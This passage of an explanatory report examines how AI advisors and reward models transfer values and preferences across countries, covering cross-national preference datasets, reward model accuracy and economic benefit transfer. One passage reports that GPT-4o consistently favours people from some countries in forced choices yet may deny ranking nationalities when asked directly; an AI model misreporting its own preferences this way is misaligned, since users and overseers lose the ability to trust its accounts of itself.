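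Larger models tend to be more consistent, but not on every question. *Polyglots or Multitudes?* tested more than thirty models on European survey questions in eight languages, using comparable human translations. On some questions all the models agreed however the researchers presented the options, while on others the answers were split. A developer therefore needs to check stability question by question, because a model can be consistent on average and still give unstable answers on some topics.

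### Trading lives between countries

The most striking claim about models' values concerns human lives. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, gave models pairs of outcomes, such as saving different numbers of people in two countries, and told them to reply only "A" or "B". They asked about each pair 20 times, half of them with the order reversed, and fitted a model of choice much like the logit, with noise that follows a bell curve. They then described the value of N lives in a given country as

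U(N) = a × ln(N) + b

and calculated how many lives in one country were worth as much as one life in another. For GPT-4o, about ten American lives were worth one Japanese life.

That ratio is very sensitive to a when a is small, just as willingness to pay is when the price coefficient is near zero. If a is the same for both countries, the exchange rate is exp((gap in b) / a). With a gap in b of 0.5, the rate is 1.6 when a is 1 and 12 when a is 0.2. So a model that barely responds to the number of lives can appear to value one nationality many times more than another, even if its preference between countries is slight.

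Khan and colleagues suspected that the forced choice was creating the ranking. They had GPT-4o compare lives in the same 11 countries on a five-point scale with "no preference" in the middle, and it chose the middle for every pair of countries. When they removed the middle option, it again favoured some countries over others.

Mazeika and colleagues partly answer this. They found that a model with no preference often picks "A" whichever outcome comes first. They average over both orders, so such a pair counts as a tie. They also report that GPT-4o's preferences across many kinds of outcomes stayed similar when they changed the language, the wording or the labels of the options. The ranking of countries therefore probably doesn't come from the order of the options. But averaging doesn't help if the model breaks ties with a faint but consistent association, because a forced choice records how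 reliably the model leans towards an option, not how strongly it prefers it.

The evidence still supports the narrower finding that GPT-4o consistently favours people from some countries when it has to choose. The tenfold exchange rate is much less certain, because it depends on the fitted curve and Khan and colleagues didn't recalculate it. The evidence doesn't show that the model would act on this ranking when it could treat people equally. But choosing "no preference" doesn't prove that it would treat them equally either, because developers train models to give such answers, and Mazeika and colleagues had already noted that GPT-4o may deny ranking nationalities when asked directly.

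It matters whether an advisor's task allows a tie. Someone asking for an opinion can accept "all lives count equally" as an answer, but an aid agency with one shipment of vaccines has to send it somewhere. A developer could test for this by giving the advisor two equally needy regions, swapping only the names of the countries, and checking whether it still picks the same country.

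## Preference data and reward models across countries

A developer who trains an advisor for many countries usually relies on a reward model trained on preferences from only a few of them. Researchers have begun to measure how well such a model predicts people's choices in other countries. In the most direct comparison, training the reward model on a country's own data raised its accuracy by an average of 3.5 percentage points, from 58.6% to 62.1%. With a stronger reward model, the same training added only 0.3 points, so much of the first gain may not reflect national differences.

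### Who compares the answers

Some widely used preference data come from very few people. A public dataset from Anthropic, for instance, contains 169,352 English-language comparisons made by 115 annotators. Two newer datasets cover more countries and record who made each choice.

For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 English speakers born in 75 countries through an online platform for paid research. The British and American samples roughly matched the census on age, gender and ethnicity. Most participants held six conversations with language models in late 2023: two about anything they liked, two about something important to them and two about something controversial where they lived. Up to four models answered each opening message in about 50 words or fewer, and the participant rated every answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect".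 Any two answers to the same message that received different ratings can serve as a comparison.

For *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) built the Community Alignment dataset with annotators in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. The annotators picked their favourite of four answers, mostly in their own language.

| | PRISM | Community Alignment |
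|---|---|---|
| Annotators | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Countries | 75, by birth | 5 |
| Comparisons in languages other than English | 1% | 66% |
| Comparisons | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Median comparisons per annotator | 19 | 67 |
| Prompts judged by at least ten people | none | 2,582 |

PRISM covers many countries but has few participants from most of them. Its participants also wrote their own prompts, so a difference between two countries can reflect what people asked about as well as what they liked. For example, Americans asked about abortion more often than participants from any other region. Community Alignment covers only five countries, but it can show how different people judge the same answers.

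The French government also collects local preference data on a national scale, through a website where visitors enter a prompt, compare two anonymous answers and vote. *compar:IA* (Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 250,000 votes between October 2024 and February 2026, with about 89% of the data in French. Little is known about the voters because the site requires no account. Schools and universities use it heavily, so students are probably overrepresented. The licence forbids developers to train on answers from proprietary models and some others, but they can use votes on those answers for testing.

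### When the answers are too alike

Preference data can't reveal a difference between populations unless the answers being compared differ in the relevant way. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a user who writes "I'm struggling with a loss". Some people would like a reply that draws on their faith, and others a secular one. If annotators see four secular answers, they can only choose on things like clarity or warmth, and their choices give the reward model no information about religious preferences.

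Developers usually get candidate answers by sampling repeatedly from one or more models. Zhang and colleagues did this with 21 models and checked where the answers fell on the two dimensions of the Inglehart–Welzel map. On average, only 15% of the sets of four answers included one that leaned toward traditional values, and 30% included one that leaned toward survival values. When the researchers instead told a model to write four answers representing diverse values, these shares rose to 60% and 53%.

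The variety made a large difference to training. The researchers used the prompts from PRISM to try to steer models toward each end of the two dimensions. Models fine-tuned on the usual kind of answers beat the original model only about half the time, roughly chance, while models fine-tuned on the varied answers won about 70 to 90% of the time. Another language model, not people, picked the preferred answers and judged the results, so the experiment shows what a model can learn from such data but doesn't measure what any population wants.

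The choice of answers shown to annotators affects tests of transfer as well as training. If French and Indian annotators both see four secular answers, a reward model trained in France may predict the Indian choices quite well. A developer could conclude that French preferences suit Indian users, even though neither group could express a preference for a religious answer.

National differences may be small for everyday requests, even when people choose among varied answers. Zhang and colleagues also surveyed 15,000 people from nationally representative samples in the same five countries about prompts such as requests for travel tips or writing help. The choices for each prompt included answers from opposite ends of one value dimension. People within each country differed widely, but the two dimensions explained little of the variation between countries. For requests like these, an advisor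 probably needs to adapt to the person more than to the country. This may not hold for the moral questions on which countries differ more in surveys.

### A general reward model in seven countries

Oh and colleagues used PRISM to test a general reward model from the open project OpenAssistant on people from seven countries. They left out countries with too few participants, as well as the United States and the United Kingdom, whose opinions they took to be the majority view. In each of the seven countries, they set aside 15% of the participants for testing and trained a separate copy of the model on the other participants' choices. The last column gives the results of their own method, explained below.

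| Country | General model | After training on local data | Change in points | After filtering and weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mexico | 51.6% | 60.9% | +9.3 | 63.4% |
| New Zealand | 56.6% | 62.6% | +6.0 | 62.3% |
| Chile | 54.5% | 60.0% | +5.5 | 59.9% |
| Canada | 60.4% | 63.6% | +3.2 | 66.1% |
| Israel | 63.0% | 66.0% | +2.9 | 67.8% |
| Australia | 59.6% | 59.9% | +0.3 | 60.3% |
| South Africa | 64.1% | 61.8% | −2.3 | 64.2% |
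| Average | 58.6% | 62.1% | +3.6 | 63.4% |

The general model's predictions for Mexicans were barely better than guessing, and local data helped most there. But the pattern across countries is hard to explain by culture. Local training added six points in New Zealand but almost nothing in Australia, and it made predictions worse in South Africa.

Much of this unevenness could be due to chance. The percentages are consistent with test sets of only 122 pairs of answers in Mexico and 281 in South Africa, so the Mexican gain comes from about eleven pairs and the South African loss from about six. If the two reward models disagree on 30% of pairs, the standard error of the change is about 5 points in Mexico and 3 in South Africa. The average over all seven countries is more precise, with a standard error of about 1.3 points.

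Even these standard errors are too small, because they treat every pair as independent. A country with 30 participants would have only four or five people in its test group, and one person with unusual tastes could affect dozens of pairs. Oh and colleagues repeated each training run three times, but this measures only how much the result depends on the order of the training data.

### Learning from disagreements

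A general model already predicts most of the preferences of a country's annotators, so Oh and colleagues concentrate training on the choices it predicts wrongly or with low confidence. For each pair, they use the Bradley–Terry formula to convert the general model's scores into the probability of the annotator's actual choice. They keep the pair only if this probability is below a threshold. A threshold of 0.5 keeps only the choices that the general model got wrong. A threshold of 0.7, used for the last column of the table, also keeps some that it got right without much confidence.

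Each remaining pair then gets a weight, where r is the general model's score for an answer:

Weight = min(exp[(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) / β], 1)

The weight is 1 if the general model gives the higher score to the answer the person preferred. If it scores the other answer higher, the weight shrinks as the gap grows, at a rate set by the constant β. In one Canadian pair, the participant preferred an answer that declined to judge Nietzsche's philosophy, but the general model scored the other answer 1.4 points higher. With β set to 1, this pair gets a weight of about 0.25. A gap of 3 points would give it a weight of 0.05.

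Filtering and weighting are both necessary. Filtering alone reduced average accuracy to 46.9%, worse than guessing. The resulting model was trained only on cases the general model got wrong, so it learned to predict the opposite even where the two populations agreed. Using both steps gave 63.4%, compared with 62.1% for ordinary local training. In a separate comparison, training on filtered pairs gave 63.7%, compared with 60.3% for a random selection of the same size, so the gain doesn't come just from using less data.

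The weighting assumes that a large disagreement is more likely to be a mistake than a real difference in values. Some of the pairs with extreme disagreement do contain garbled or offensive answers. But if a population holds a view that the general model scores very low, the method gives that view less weight. The same method, applied to the European health surveys, would have given the least weight to the Portuguese answers that differed most from the British ones, and those answers were the main evidence that British values didn't suit Portugal.

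The choice of settings may also slightly inflate the result. Oh and colleagues divided participants into a training group and a test group, and they show how accuracy on the countries' own preferences changes with the threshold and β. If they used those results to pick the settings, some of the 1.3-point advantage over ordinary local training would come from tuning the settings to the test group.

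### Why the gain is not a transfer error

The 3.6 points are not a reliable estimate of the accuracy lost by using a foreign reward model. When Oh and colleagues repeated the experiment with Tülu 3, a larger and more recent model, it averaged 62.6% without local training and 62.9% with it. Even without local training, Tülu 3 was slightly more accurate than the locally trained OpenAssistant model. Filtering and weighting, which had helped the older model, reduced Tülu 3's accuracy to 61.8%.

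One explanation is that local training also adapts a reward model to the dataset. PRISM's answers are short, and many concern politics, religion or other disputed subjects. A model that has mostly seen longer answers to practical questions can learn from Chilean data how people judge 50-word answers about abortion, which would help it predict Canadians' judgments too. To separate this effect from learning Chileans' preferences, the researchers could have trained a copy on the same amount of Canadian data and tested it on Chileans.

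In *MVPBench*, Liang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write one answer that suited a PRISM participant's stated preferences and another that went against them. Fine-tuning on these answers raised the measured alignment of Llama 2 models from 44% to more than 99.6%. People agree with their own earlier choices less often than that, so the models had probably learned to recognise how GPT-4o writes a suitable answer.

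Disagreement between people also makes 62% hard to interpret. If 70% of Mexicans prefer one answer and 30% the other, a reward model that always identifies the majority's favourite will mispredict 30% of individual choices. PRISM can't show how close 62% is to the best possible score, because each participant rated answers to their own prompts. Its participants answered in English, and Oh and colleagues warn that their models may not suit Mexicans or Chileans who use an advisor in Spanish.

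### Separate models for five countries

Community Alignment has enough data to train a separate model for each of its five countries. Dey, Joshi and colleagues (2026) did this in *PALMs* with Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, using between 92,000 and 193,000 preference pairs per country. They trained the model directly on people's choices, without a separate reward model.

They also gave the model possible reasons for each choice. Another language model used the annotator's age, gender, ethnicity, education and politics to explain the choice through five psychological theories, covering personality, national culture, personal values, moral intuitions and beliefs about the world. One explanation might be that an annotator chose an answer that defers to parents because they value tradition. These explanations are guesses, since nobody asked the annotators for their reasons. The model being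 trained received the explanations as input but didn't have to reproduce them.

Dey and colleagues then had each model answer as people from its country would, and compared its answers with human data on personality, cultural norms, political opinions and morality. The table shows overall scores averaged over the five countries, where 1 would be a perfect match.

| Model | Average score |
|---|---|
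| CultureLLM, trained on survey answers | 0.45 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, no further training | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained on local preference data | 0.63 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, no further training | 0.63 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, local data with general explanations | 0.64 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, local data with explanations from psychological theory | 0.69 |

The survey-trained model scored below the untrained Llama model overall in every country. Dey and colleagues suggest that training on survey answers can narrow the range of people a model represents. That is plausible, but the two models also differed in size, because they built their version of CultureLLM on a Llama model with 70 billion parameters and compared it with one that has 8 billion. A fair test would compare the 70-billion-parameter model before and after the survey training. Survey answers can also be useful in prompts. In the experiment with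 value profiles from Ghana and elsewhere, models did better when the prompt included people's answers.

The results for the local models are encouraging, but they don't show how poorly a model trained on one country's preferences works for another, because Dey and colleagues compare the Italian model with general models, not with the French one. If the French model predicted Italian opinions equally well, the gains would come from training on good preference data, whatever its country of origin.

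Another of their tests reduces the problem of adapting to a dataset. They trained models on Community Alignment and then predicted the choices of PRISM participants from the same countries, so the models can't have learned PRISM's format from their training data. The Brazilian model was right 68.7% of the time, compared with 63.5% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the Indian model was right 64.2% of the time, compared with 59.3% for Gemini. To properly test transfer between countries, the researchers would also need to run the Brazilian model on Indians and the Indian model on Brazilians.

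### Disagreement within countries

Preference data from a single country include disagreement among its own people. For *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rate answers to prompts about gender for toxicity, helpfulness and three other qualities. About three people rated each answer, and their ratings differed in 85% of cases.

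Agreement was low even among similar people. For toxicity ratings, Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when raters agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than chance, ranged from 0.33 among conservatives to 0.44 among Black raters. Men rated the answers 18% less toxic than women did, and conservatives rated them 27% more emotionally aware than liberals did. Ali and colleagues included country in the same analysis, but their main results describe no effect of it. This is weak evidence that Germans and Americans agree, since the study covered one subject and two rich Western countries.

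They also trained models on ratings from one group at a time, but did not do this for individual countries. Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower on toxicity than models trained on men's. Training on everyone's ratings lowered toxicity by 0.242, so the choice between women's and men's ratings had about a seventh of the effect of training on ratings.

How a developer combines conflicting ratings can matter more. Training on every individual rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than training on the majority's verdict. Some of this advantage may come from having more data, since keeping one verdict per answer leaves about a third as many training examples. But a majority vote also discards minority views, so a developer who pools ratings from several countries this way could lose the views of the smallest countries.

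Kirk and colleagues come closest to testing transfer between groups. They took the language model that a random sample of PRISM participants rated highest, then checked how much other people liked it. When the sample included only American men, Americans as a whole tended to be less satisfied with the chosen model than when a representative sample of the same size chose. When it included only white Americans, average satisfaction was slightly higher, but non-white Americans were worse off. A developer who looked only at the average would have preferred the white sample. No model was the favourite of more than 45% of the people who saw it alongside three others.

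### Surface features that don't transfer

A reward model can also fail in a new country where people want the same things. Suppose a patient always picks doctors who take time to explain the options, and all of these doctors happen to be family doctors. An advisor trained on these choices might learn that the patient likes family doctors. In a country where specialists are the ones who take time to explain the options, it would send people with the same priorities to the wrong doctor.

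The patient example comes from *Deep Value Benchmark*, in which Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues (2025) tested for this kind of error. They showed language models a series of choices by one user in which a value and a surface feature always went together. The user might always choose a formal assistant that puts avoiding harm first and reject an informal one that puts justice first. The final question swapped the surface features, so the user had to choose between an informal assistant that avoids harm and a formal one that favours justice.

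Across nine models, the prediction followed the underlying value 30% of the time and the surface feature the other 70%. Showing the models 40 earlier choices instead of 5 made no real difference. The 30% figure rose to 33% when Ashkinaze and colleagues told the models to look for the deeper value, and fell to 25% when the models reasoned before answering.

The test is deliberately hard because the value and the feature always appeared together, so the earlier choices fit either explanation equally well. Some real users also do care about formality. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and they learned from examples in a prompt rather than from training. For these reasons, the 30% figure is not an estimate of how often a reward model would fail abroad. But the result does show that a model can correctly predict every choice in the study population and still have learned the wrong reason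 for those choices.

Dey and colleagues' model trained with general explanations matched national surveys better than the Llama model without this training. But on a separate benchmark of personal preferences, it was right only 53% of the time, compared with 62% for the Llama model. It may have learned patterns from the Community Alignment dataset that didn't apply elsewhere.

Economists can reduce this risk by choosing predictors from theory, but nobody chooses the features that a reward model uses. Developers can instead break the link in the data, for example by showing annotators a formal and an informal version of every answer. They can also test the reward model in a population where the usual link is weaker or reversed.

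### Leaving out one country at a time

None of the main experiments in these studies includes the comparison that Bateman and colleagues made for river quality, where they predicted each country's values from the other four. Community Alignment could support much of it. To test transfer to India, a developer would train one reward model on data from the United States, France, Italy and Brazil, and another on the same number of preference comparisons from India. Both would start from the same general model and learn the same format, so any difference in their results would mostly reflect the change of population. The developer would test both on new prompts, with Indians whose choices neither model had seen, and then repeat this for each of the other countries.

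Judging the gap requires a third figure, the highest accuracy any model could reach in predicting these choices. The agreement rate between two raters is a useful reference, but it can be lower than this maximum. If 80% of Indians prefer answer A, two random Indians agree 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), while a model that always predicts A is right 80% of the time. With ten or more raters for a prompt, the developer can predict each person's choice from the majority of the others and use the accuracy of those predictions as an approximate upper limit. The raters must come from the same country, so the developer would first have to check how many of the 2,582 shared prompts have enough raters in each country.

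The results for India might look like this, with invented numbers:

| Prediction | Accuracy on Indian choices |
|---|---|
| Guessing | 50% |
| Reward model trained on the other four countries | 60% |
| Reward model trained on India | 64% |
| Majority of other Indian raters | 72% |

In this case, using foreign data loses 4 points. Even with local data, the reward model falls another 8 points short, so improving the model could help more than collecting more Indian comparisons. A developer would need about 750 independent pairs to distinguish a 4-point loss from chance if the two models disagree on 30% of them. The largest of the seven test sets in Oh and colleagues' experiment had about 460 pairs.

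Accuracy still doesn't measure how wrong an advisor's trade-offs would be. Measuring this requires choices that involve a price or a delay. Raters could compare recommendations for a direct flight and a flight with a stop, while researchers vary the extra cost of the direct one. If Indian raters switch to the cheaper flight when the difference exceeds $40, and a reward model trained on raters elsewhere switches at $60, the transfer error is 50%.

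The prices have to be close to the point where people change their minds. If the researchers offered the direct flight only at $20 or $100 extra, the reward model and the typical rater would always make the same choice, so the model would score perfectly even with a 50% error. A model trained on the other countries could pass the test and still give bad advice about every direct flight that costs between $40 and $60 extra.

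A delay works in much the same way, but researchers have to decide in advance what to measure. Suppose raters would need at least $130 in a year to give up $100 today, and the reward model predicts that they would accept $115. The error is about 12% of the later payment but 50% of the compensation for waiting. The second figure better measures the error in predicted patience, because $100 of the later payment only replaces the money the person gave up.

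Some raters should receive what they choose, in their own currency, because comparing only hypothetical choices can't reveal hypothetical bias that all five countries share.

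## When to transfer, when to adjust and when to ask

A transferred value can be far from the true value and still lead to the right recommendation, depending on the choice the user faces. Suppose an AI advisor values an hour of a user's time at $10 and its error is 39%, the median that Kaul and colleagues found. The error is a percentage of the true value, so the hour could be worth as little as $7.19 or as much as $16.39. Paying $5 to save the hour is right anywhere in that range. Paying $8 is right if the hour is worth $10 but wrong if it is worth $7.19.

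### How much error a recommendation can survive

The advice is wrong only if the true value lies on the other side of the price. The smallest transfer error that would put it there is

Error needed to change the advice = |transferred value − price| / price × 100%

With a transferred value of $10, this gives 100% for a price of $5, 25% for $8 and 33% for $15, which the advisor recommends against paying. The direction of the error also matters, because at $8 only an overestimate can do harm. A user whose hour is worth more than $10 should pay anyway.

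Even a wide margin can be too small. In about one of every seven transfers that Kaul and colleagues collected, the transferred value was more than 2.7 times the measured one. If the same were true here, the hour would be worth less than $3.70, and even the $5 advice would be wrong. For the Polish lake, cleaning cost $50 a household, and the higher Norwegian figure was $96 after adjustment for price levels. The recommendation would still have been right if that figure were up to 92% too high, but it was more than 600% too high.

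Mistakes near the threshold are the easiest to make, but they cost little. A user who pays $8 for an hour worth $7.19 loses 81 cents, while one who pays $8 for an hour worth $2 loses $6. A developer who counts only how often the advice is wrong would treat these two mistakes as equal.

The stakes grow with the size and length of the commitment. Suppose the advisor values the user's time at $10 an hour and recommends a flat that costs an extra $1,800 a year because it saves 200 hours of commuting, worth $2,000. If the user's time is really worth $7.19 an hour, the saving is worth about $1,440 and the user loses about $360 a year. A tenant can move when the lease ends, but a buyer may be stuck with the mistake for decades. The OECD chapter on value transfer reproduces a similar scale for governments, in which the accuracy needed rises from early screening of options to policy decisions to compensation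 awarded by a court.

### One mistake shared by a whole country

Suppose an hour is worth $7 to each of a million users, and a toll road that saves an hour costs $8. If the advisor values everyone's hour at $10, they all pay the toll and lose a total of $1 million. If the advisor's value is $3 too high for half of them and $3 too low for the rest, only half pay and the total loss is $500,000.

Scattered errors still hurt the people who get bad advice. But a road planner who averaged the scattered values would get the correct $7, while one who used the shared value would overstate the benefits of a new road by 43%.

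A shared mistake can also change the market. If most drivers use the same advisor, the toll company can raise its price towards $10 without losing customers. Users can't discover the mistake by comparing the advice they get, because it is all the same. The one advantage is that a developer who finds the mistake can correct it for everyone at once.

For a government, counting the wrong people can do more damage than using the wrong value. The OECD describes a British decision to withhold a licence to take water from the River Kennet. A judicial review overturned the decision after finding that the analysts had counted 75 times too many households as valuing the river.

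### Guidance on choosing a method

Johnston and colleagues advise analysts to begin with the decision, defining which change to value, whose values count and how accurate the figure needs to be before searching for studies. The choice of method depends on what data exist, how much adjustment those data need, how well each method has done in similar cases and how the result will be used.

They usually prefer function transfer, except when a study covers the same region and population as the new decision and, often, when income-adjusted figures from a similar country are available.

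Besides comparing the populations, Johnston and colleagues ask whether the good being valued is the same, whether the change is about as large, whether people gain or lose something, and what substitutes they have. The value placed on a ten-minute wait at a clinic is a poor guide to the value placed on a day's wait at a border, even for the same person.

The OECD finds little evidence that the conditions for copying a value unadjusted ever hold, but it accepts rough methods when a rough estimate is enough. One example is a table from Germany's environment agency that gives the damage in euros per tonne of pollution. For fine particles from road traffic, the figure is €364,100 in towns and €122,800 in the countryside, but for industry the two figures are nearly equal. A developer who gives an advisor a table of values may need to distinguish between settings as much as between countries, since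 an hour in an airport lounge is a different good from an hour at a roadside.

Johnston and colleagues also recommend repeating the transfer with other studies and assumptions to see whether the conclusion holds. An analyst who lacks the information or resources to do a transfer properly should not do one. An advisor in that position can explain the trade-off and leave the choice to the user.

### When a local study is worth its cost

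Nobody measures values again for every decision. The US Federal Highway Administration, for example, does not commission research on the value of travel time for each new highway (Choices magazine, 2005).

Allen and Loomis (2004), in *Economic Value of Original Non-Market Valuation Research*, estimated how large a project must be before a new survey is worth its cost. They used an equation built from 701 estimates of the value of outdoor recreation to predict 95 values that researchers had measured directly. To avoid counting survey noise as transfer error, they included only the part of each error that lay outside the measured value's 95% confidence interval. That part still averaged 72%, with a standard error of 29 percentage points.

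Allen and Loomis put the cost of a good survey at $100,000 to $300,000. Dividing that cost by the percentage error gives the project size at which the survey costs as much as the error it avoids. Allowing for uncertainty in both figures, they concluded that a survey is unlikely to be worth its cost for a project with benefits below about $78,000 and likely to be worth it above about $1.9 million.

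The equation may look more accurate in this test than it would be at a new site, because 58 of the 95 values came from the data used to estimate it. A larger problem is that the calculation treats every dollar of error as a dollar lost. Suppose a park costs $100,000 and the transferred benefit is $2 million. Even if the true benefit is half that, the park is worth building, and a survey would have wasted money.

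In *The value of a non-market value*, Pannell (2025) describes a model he built with five co-authors. It values a study only by how much it improves the decision, and Pannell adds that information has no value if nobody uses it. The team applied the model to a water quality project, using experts' judgments of how accurate each valuation method is. The net benefit of a study varied widely with the size of the project, how much people already knew, and the accuracy and cost of the method.

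In an example with invented numbers, an AI advisor serves users in a new country who can often save an hour by paying $8. From foreign data, the developer thinks there is a 75% chance that an hour is worth $12 to them and a 25% chance that it is worth $4. The expected value is $10, so without a survey the advisor recommends paying, for an expected gain of $2 per choice. If a survey revealed the true value, the advisor would recommend paying only when the hour is worth $12. The expected gain would then be 75% of $4, or $3, so a perfect survey is worth $1 per choice. The table shows how quickly the survey's value falls if it can mistake one value of an hour for the other.

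| Chance that the survey is right | Value per choice | Choices needed to repay a $200,000 survey |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $1.00 | 200,000 |
| 80% | $0.20 | 1,000,000 |
| 70% | $0 | Never |

The 70% survey is worthless because it can't change the advice. Even after a low result, the expected value of an hour would be $8.50, which is above the $8 price, so the advisor would still recommend paying. If the price were $3, even a perfect survey would be worthless, because paying would be right at either value.

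Allen and Loomis note that a study's value should include its benefit to every decision it informs. A new survey is therefore easier to justify for an AI advisor than for a lake regulator, since it can improve millions of choices. It is also easier to justify in a large country. A developer with 50,000 users in a country might never recover the cost of a survey there, even if the foreign value suits those users badly.

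### Combining a national estimate with a user's answers

An advisor can ask the person affected, which a regulator usually can't. One user's answers are noisy, so the advisor should combine them with what it knows about the country:

Estimate = w × average of the user's answers + (1 − w) × national average

The weight w on the answers is

w = variance between people / (variance between people + answer noise / number of questions)

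Answer noise is the variance of a person's answers around their true value. The advisor should rely mostly on the user's answers when people differ a lot and answer consistently, and stay close to the national average when people are much alike and answer erratically.

The table assumes that the two variances are equal, the national average is $10 and the user's answers average $20.

| Questions | Weight on the answers | Estimate | Typical remaining error, compared with asking nothing |
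|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | $10.00 | 100% |
| 1 | 0.50 | $15.00 | 71% |
| 4 | 0.80 | $18.00 | 45% |
| 16 | 0.94 | $19.41 | 24% |

The first question removes more error than the next three together. Asking also reduces the error from a bad transfer. If the national average is $4 too high, the estimate is on average $2 too high after one answer and 80 cents too high after four.

An advisor in a country without local data should give the answers even more weight, because it has to allow for error in the national average. It can do this by adding the variance of that error to the variance between people. If both variances equal the error variance of a single answer, one answer gets a weight of 0.67 and four together get 0.89.

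A developer can find the weight for a single answer by asking a sample of people the same question twice, ideally some time apart, and calculating the correlation between their answers. The correlation was about 0.91 within Bateman and colleagues' interviews but only 0.49 over four weeks in Abdel Haq and colleagues' study, though the questions also differed.

The advisor should ask only if the answer could change its advice. Suppose the value users place on an hour follows a bell curve around $10 with a standard deviation of $4, and their answers are equally noisy. If the user can save an hour for $9, one question improves the decision by about 70 cents on average, but if the price is $3, the gain is less than a cent. A question that takes ten seconds costs the user about 3 cents of time, so the advisor should ask when the price is $9 and recommend paying without asking when it is $3.

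### The limits of asking

Answering one ten-second question is a small burden, but a hotel room has a view, a floor, a minibar and cancellation terms, and few people would answer four questions about each room. The advisor could ask only about the feature that distinguishes the two best rooms. It could also remember earlier answers, although a preference from a work trip may not hold on a family holiday.

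Asking more questions removes only the errors that vary from one answer to the next. If a user always says they would pay $20 but never pays more than $10, asking again won't correct the error, and the formula will make the advisor more confident in the wrong figure. Comparing the answers with real purchases can help reveal this kind of error. If two answers contradict each other, the advisor can show the user both and ask which is right, because averaging them might hide a misunderstanding.

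Personal questions can also reveal more than the advisor needs. Asking "Would you pay $12 to arrive an hour earlier?" reveals less than asking for a salary, and it measures the value of the user's time more directly.

The formula can treat people differently because of their nationality. Suppose two users both answer $20, but one comes from a country where the average is $10 and the other from a country where it is $30. After one question, the advisor would value their hours at $15 and $25. This reduces error on average if the national figures are right, but a user might reasonably object to an advisor that adjusts their answer because of where they live. After four questions, the estimates are $18 and $22, so asking more questions reduces the effect of nationality. The advisor should follow explicit instructions without averaging. If a user says not to spend more than $12, it should keep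 to that limit even if it estimates that the user would happily pay $15.

One user's answers cannot settle a choice that affects others. Someone buying a wood stove can decide what warmth and fuel are worth to them, but not how much the smoke harms the neighbours. A ministry's advisor would have to ask a sample of everyone affected. The advisor's users would be a poor sample in many countries, since they are likely to be richer and younger than the population as a whole.

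### A shared default, an adjusted default or a national model

The advisor still needs a starting point before it asks any questions. The developer can use one default for everyone, adjust that default by country, or train a separate model for each country.

The weighting formula applies here too, with countries in place of people. The weight on local data is the variance between countries divided by the sum of that variance and the sampling variance of the local average. A shared default gives local data a weight of 0, and a national model trained only on local data gives them a weight of 1. Suppose the standard deviation is $4 across national averages and $20 across individual answers within a country. With 25 local respondents, the best weight is 0.5. Using only their average would be no more accurate than using the shared default, while a value halfway between the two would cut the typical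 error by 29%. With 225 respondents, the best weight rises to 0.9.

The OECD describes a study in which Brouwer and colleagues asked people in Greece, Italy, Spain and Australia to value saving water during droughts. Pooling data from several countries and adjusting for differences between their populations reduced transfer error considerably, but differences in preferences that the surveys had not recorded still mattered.

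| Design | Where it works best | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| One shared default | Similar countries and choices with a wide margin for error | Large errors in countries unlike those that supplied the data |
| Default adjusted by country | Amounts of money across wide income gaps, and countries with small local samples | One wrong adjustment affects every user in the country |
| Separate national model | Countries with plenty of local preference data and persistent differences in values | Cost, and control over whose values the model learns |

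A national model is hard to justify for prices alone, because a developer can give a shared model a table of local amounts. The case is better for moral and practical advice, where no income formula applies. But in Oh and colleagues' experiment, local training improved the stronger reward model's predictions only slightly. A developer would also have to repeat the training and safety tests for every country and every new version. A national model also doesn't suit some residents, such as a Kenyan living in Norway.

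A government that commissions a national model may want it to reflect the government's values instead of the public's. Semafor's *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi’s G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version* describes plans for a model that is fluent in the local Arabic dialect and may restrict content. One person who worked on the project said the United Arab Emirates hoped the chatbot would project a political line consistent with the monarchy's. OpenAI planned to keep offering the global version in the country, with changes where Emirati law prohibits certain content. Preference data from residents could show whether a national model suits the population, but only if people feel free to answer honestly.

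### What developers have published about adapting to users

OpenAI's stated approach is closest to a shared model with local adjustments. *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) says that few countries can build a leading model themselves and that most want to adapt an existing one. OpenAI was testing a version of ChatGPT for students in Estonia that uses the local curriculum and teaching methods. In ChatGPT, localisation may change the language or tone but not the substance or balance of the facts. If the law requires OpenAI to leave something out, ChatGPT must tell the user what kind of information is missing and why.

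This rule protects facts, but how much a user values an hour is a preference. An advisor could give a Kenyan user and a Norwegian user the same facts about a toll road and still recommend it only to the Norwegian.

OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, deals more directly with preferences. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, which OpenAI published on 29 October 2026, says models need to understand people's intentions and values to handle situations their instructions don't cover. The revision also added a default to follow relevant social norms, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). Norms about gifts, tipping or family duties differ between countries, so the default gives a model some reason to adapt its advice.

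OpenAI's new rules on context match several of the limits on asking. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) reports that a model should not treat a single request as a lasting preference and should keep what a user said separate from what it inferred. An inferred preference must never override an explicit instruction. If an action is unclear, sensitive or costly, the model should state its assumption or ask, as when an agent that pays bills automatically finds that the bank details on a bill have changed. Personal details must stay in their proper setting, so a model that knows a user is pregnant must not reveal it in a draft to her colleagues.

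Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a passage warning models not to privately decide what someone "really" wants. A model may predict what users would choose on reflection and raise points they have overlooked, but it should not treat its prediction as their decision. An estimate that combines national data with a few answers is such a prediction. Mowshowitz also complains that many of the spec's new examples have obvious answers and give little guidance for hard cases.

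Anthropic has a public document of the same kind for its Claude models, *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which says that some models the company built for specialised uses don't fully fit it. A government or company that buys a specialised advisor should therefore check which rules the developer applied to it.

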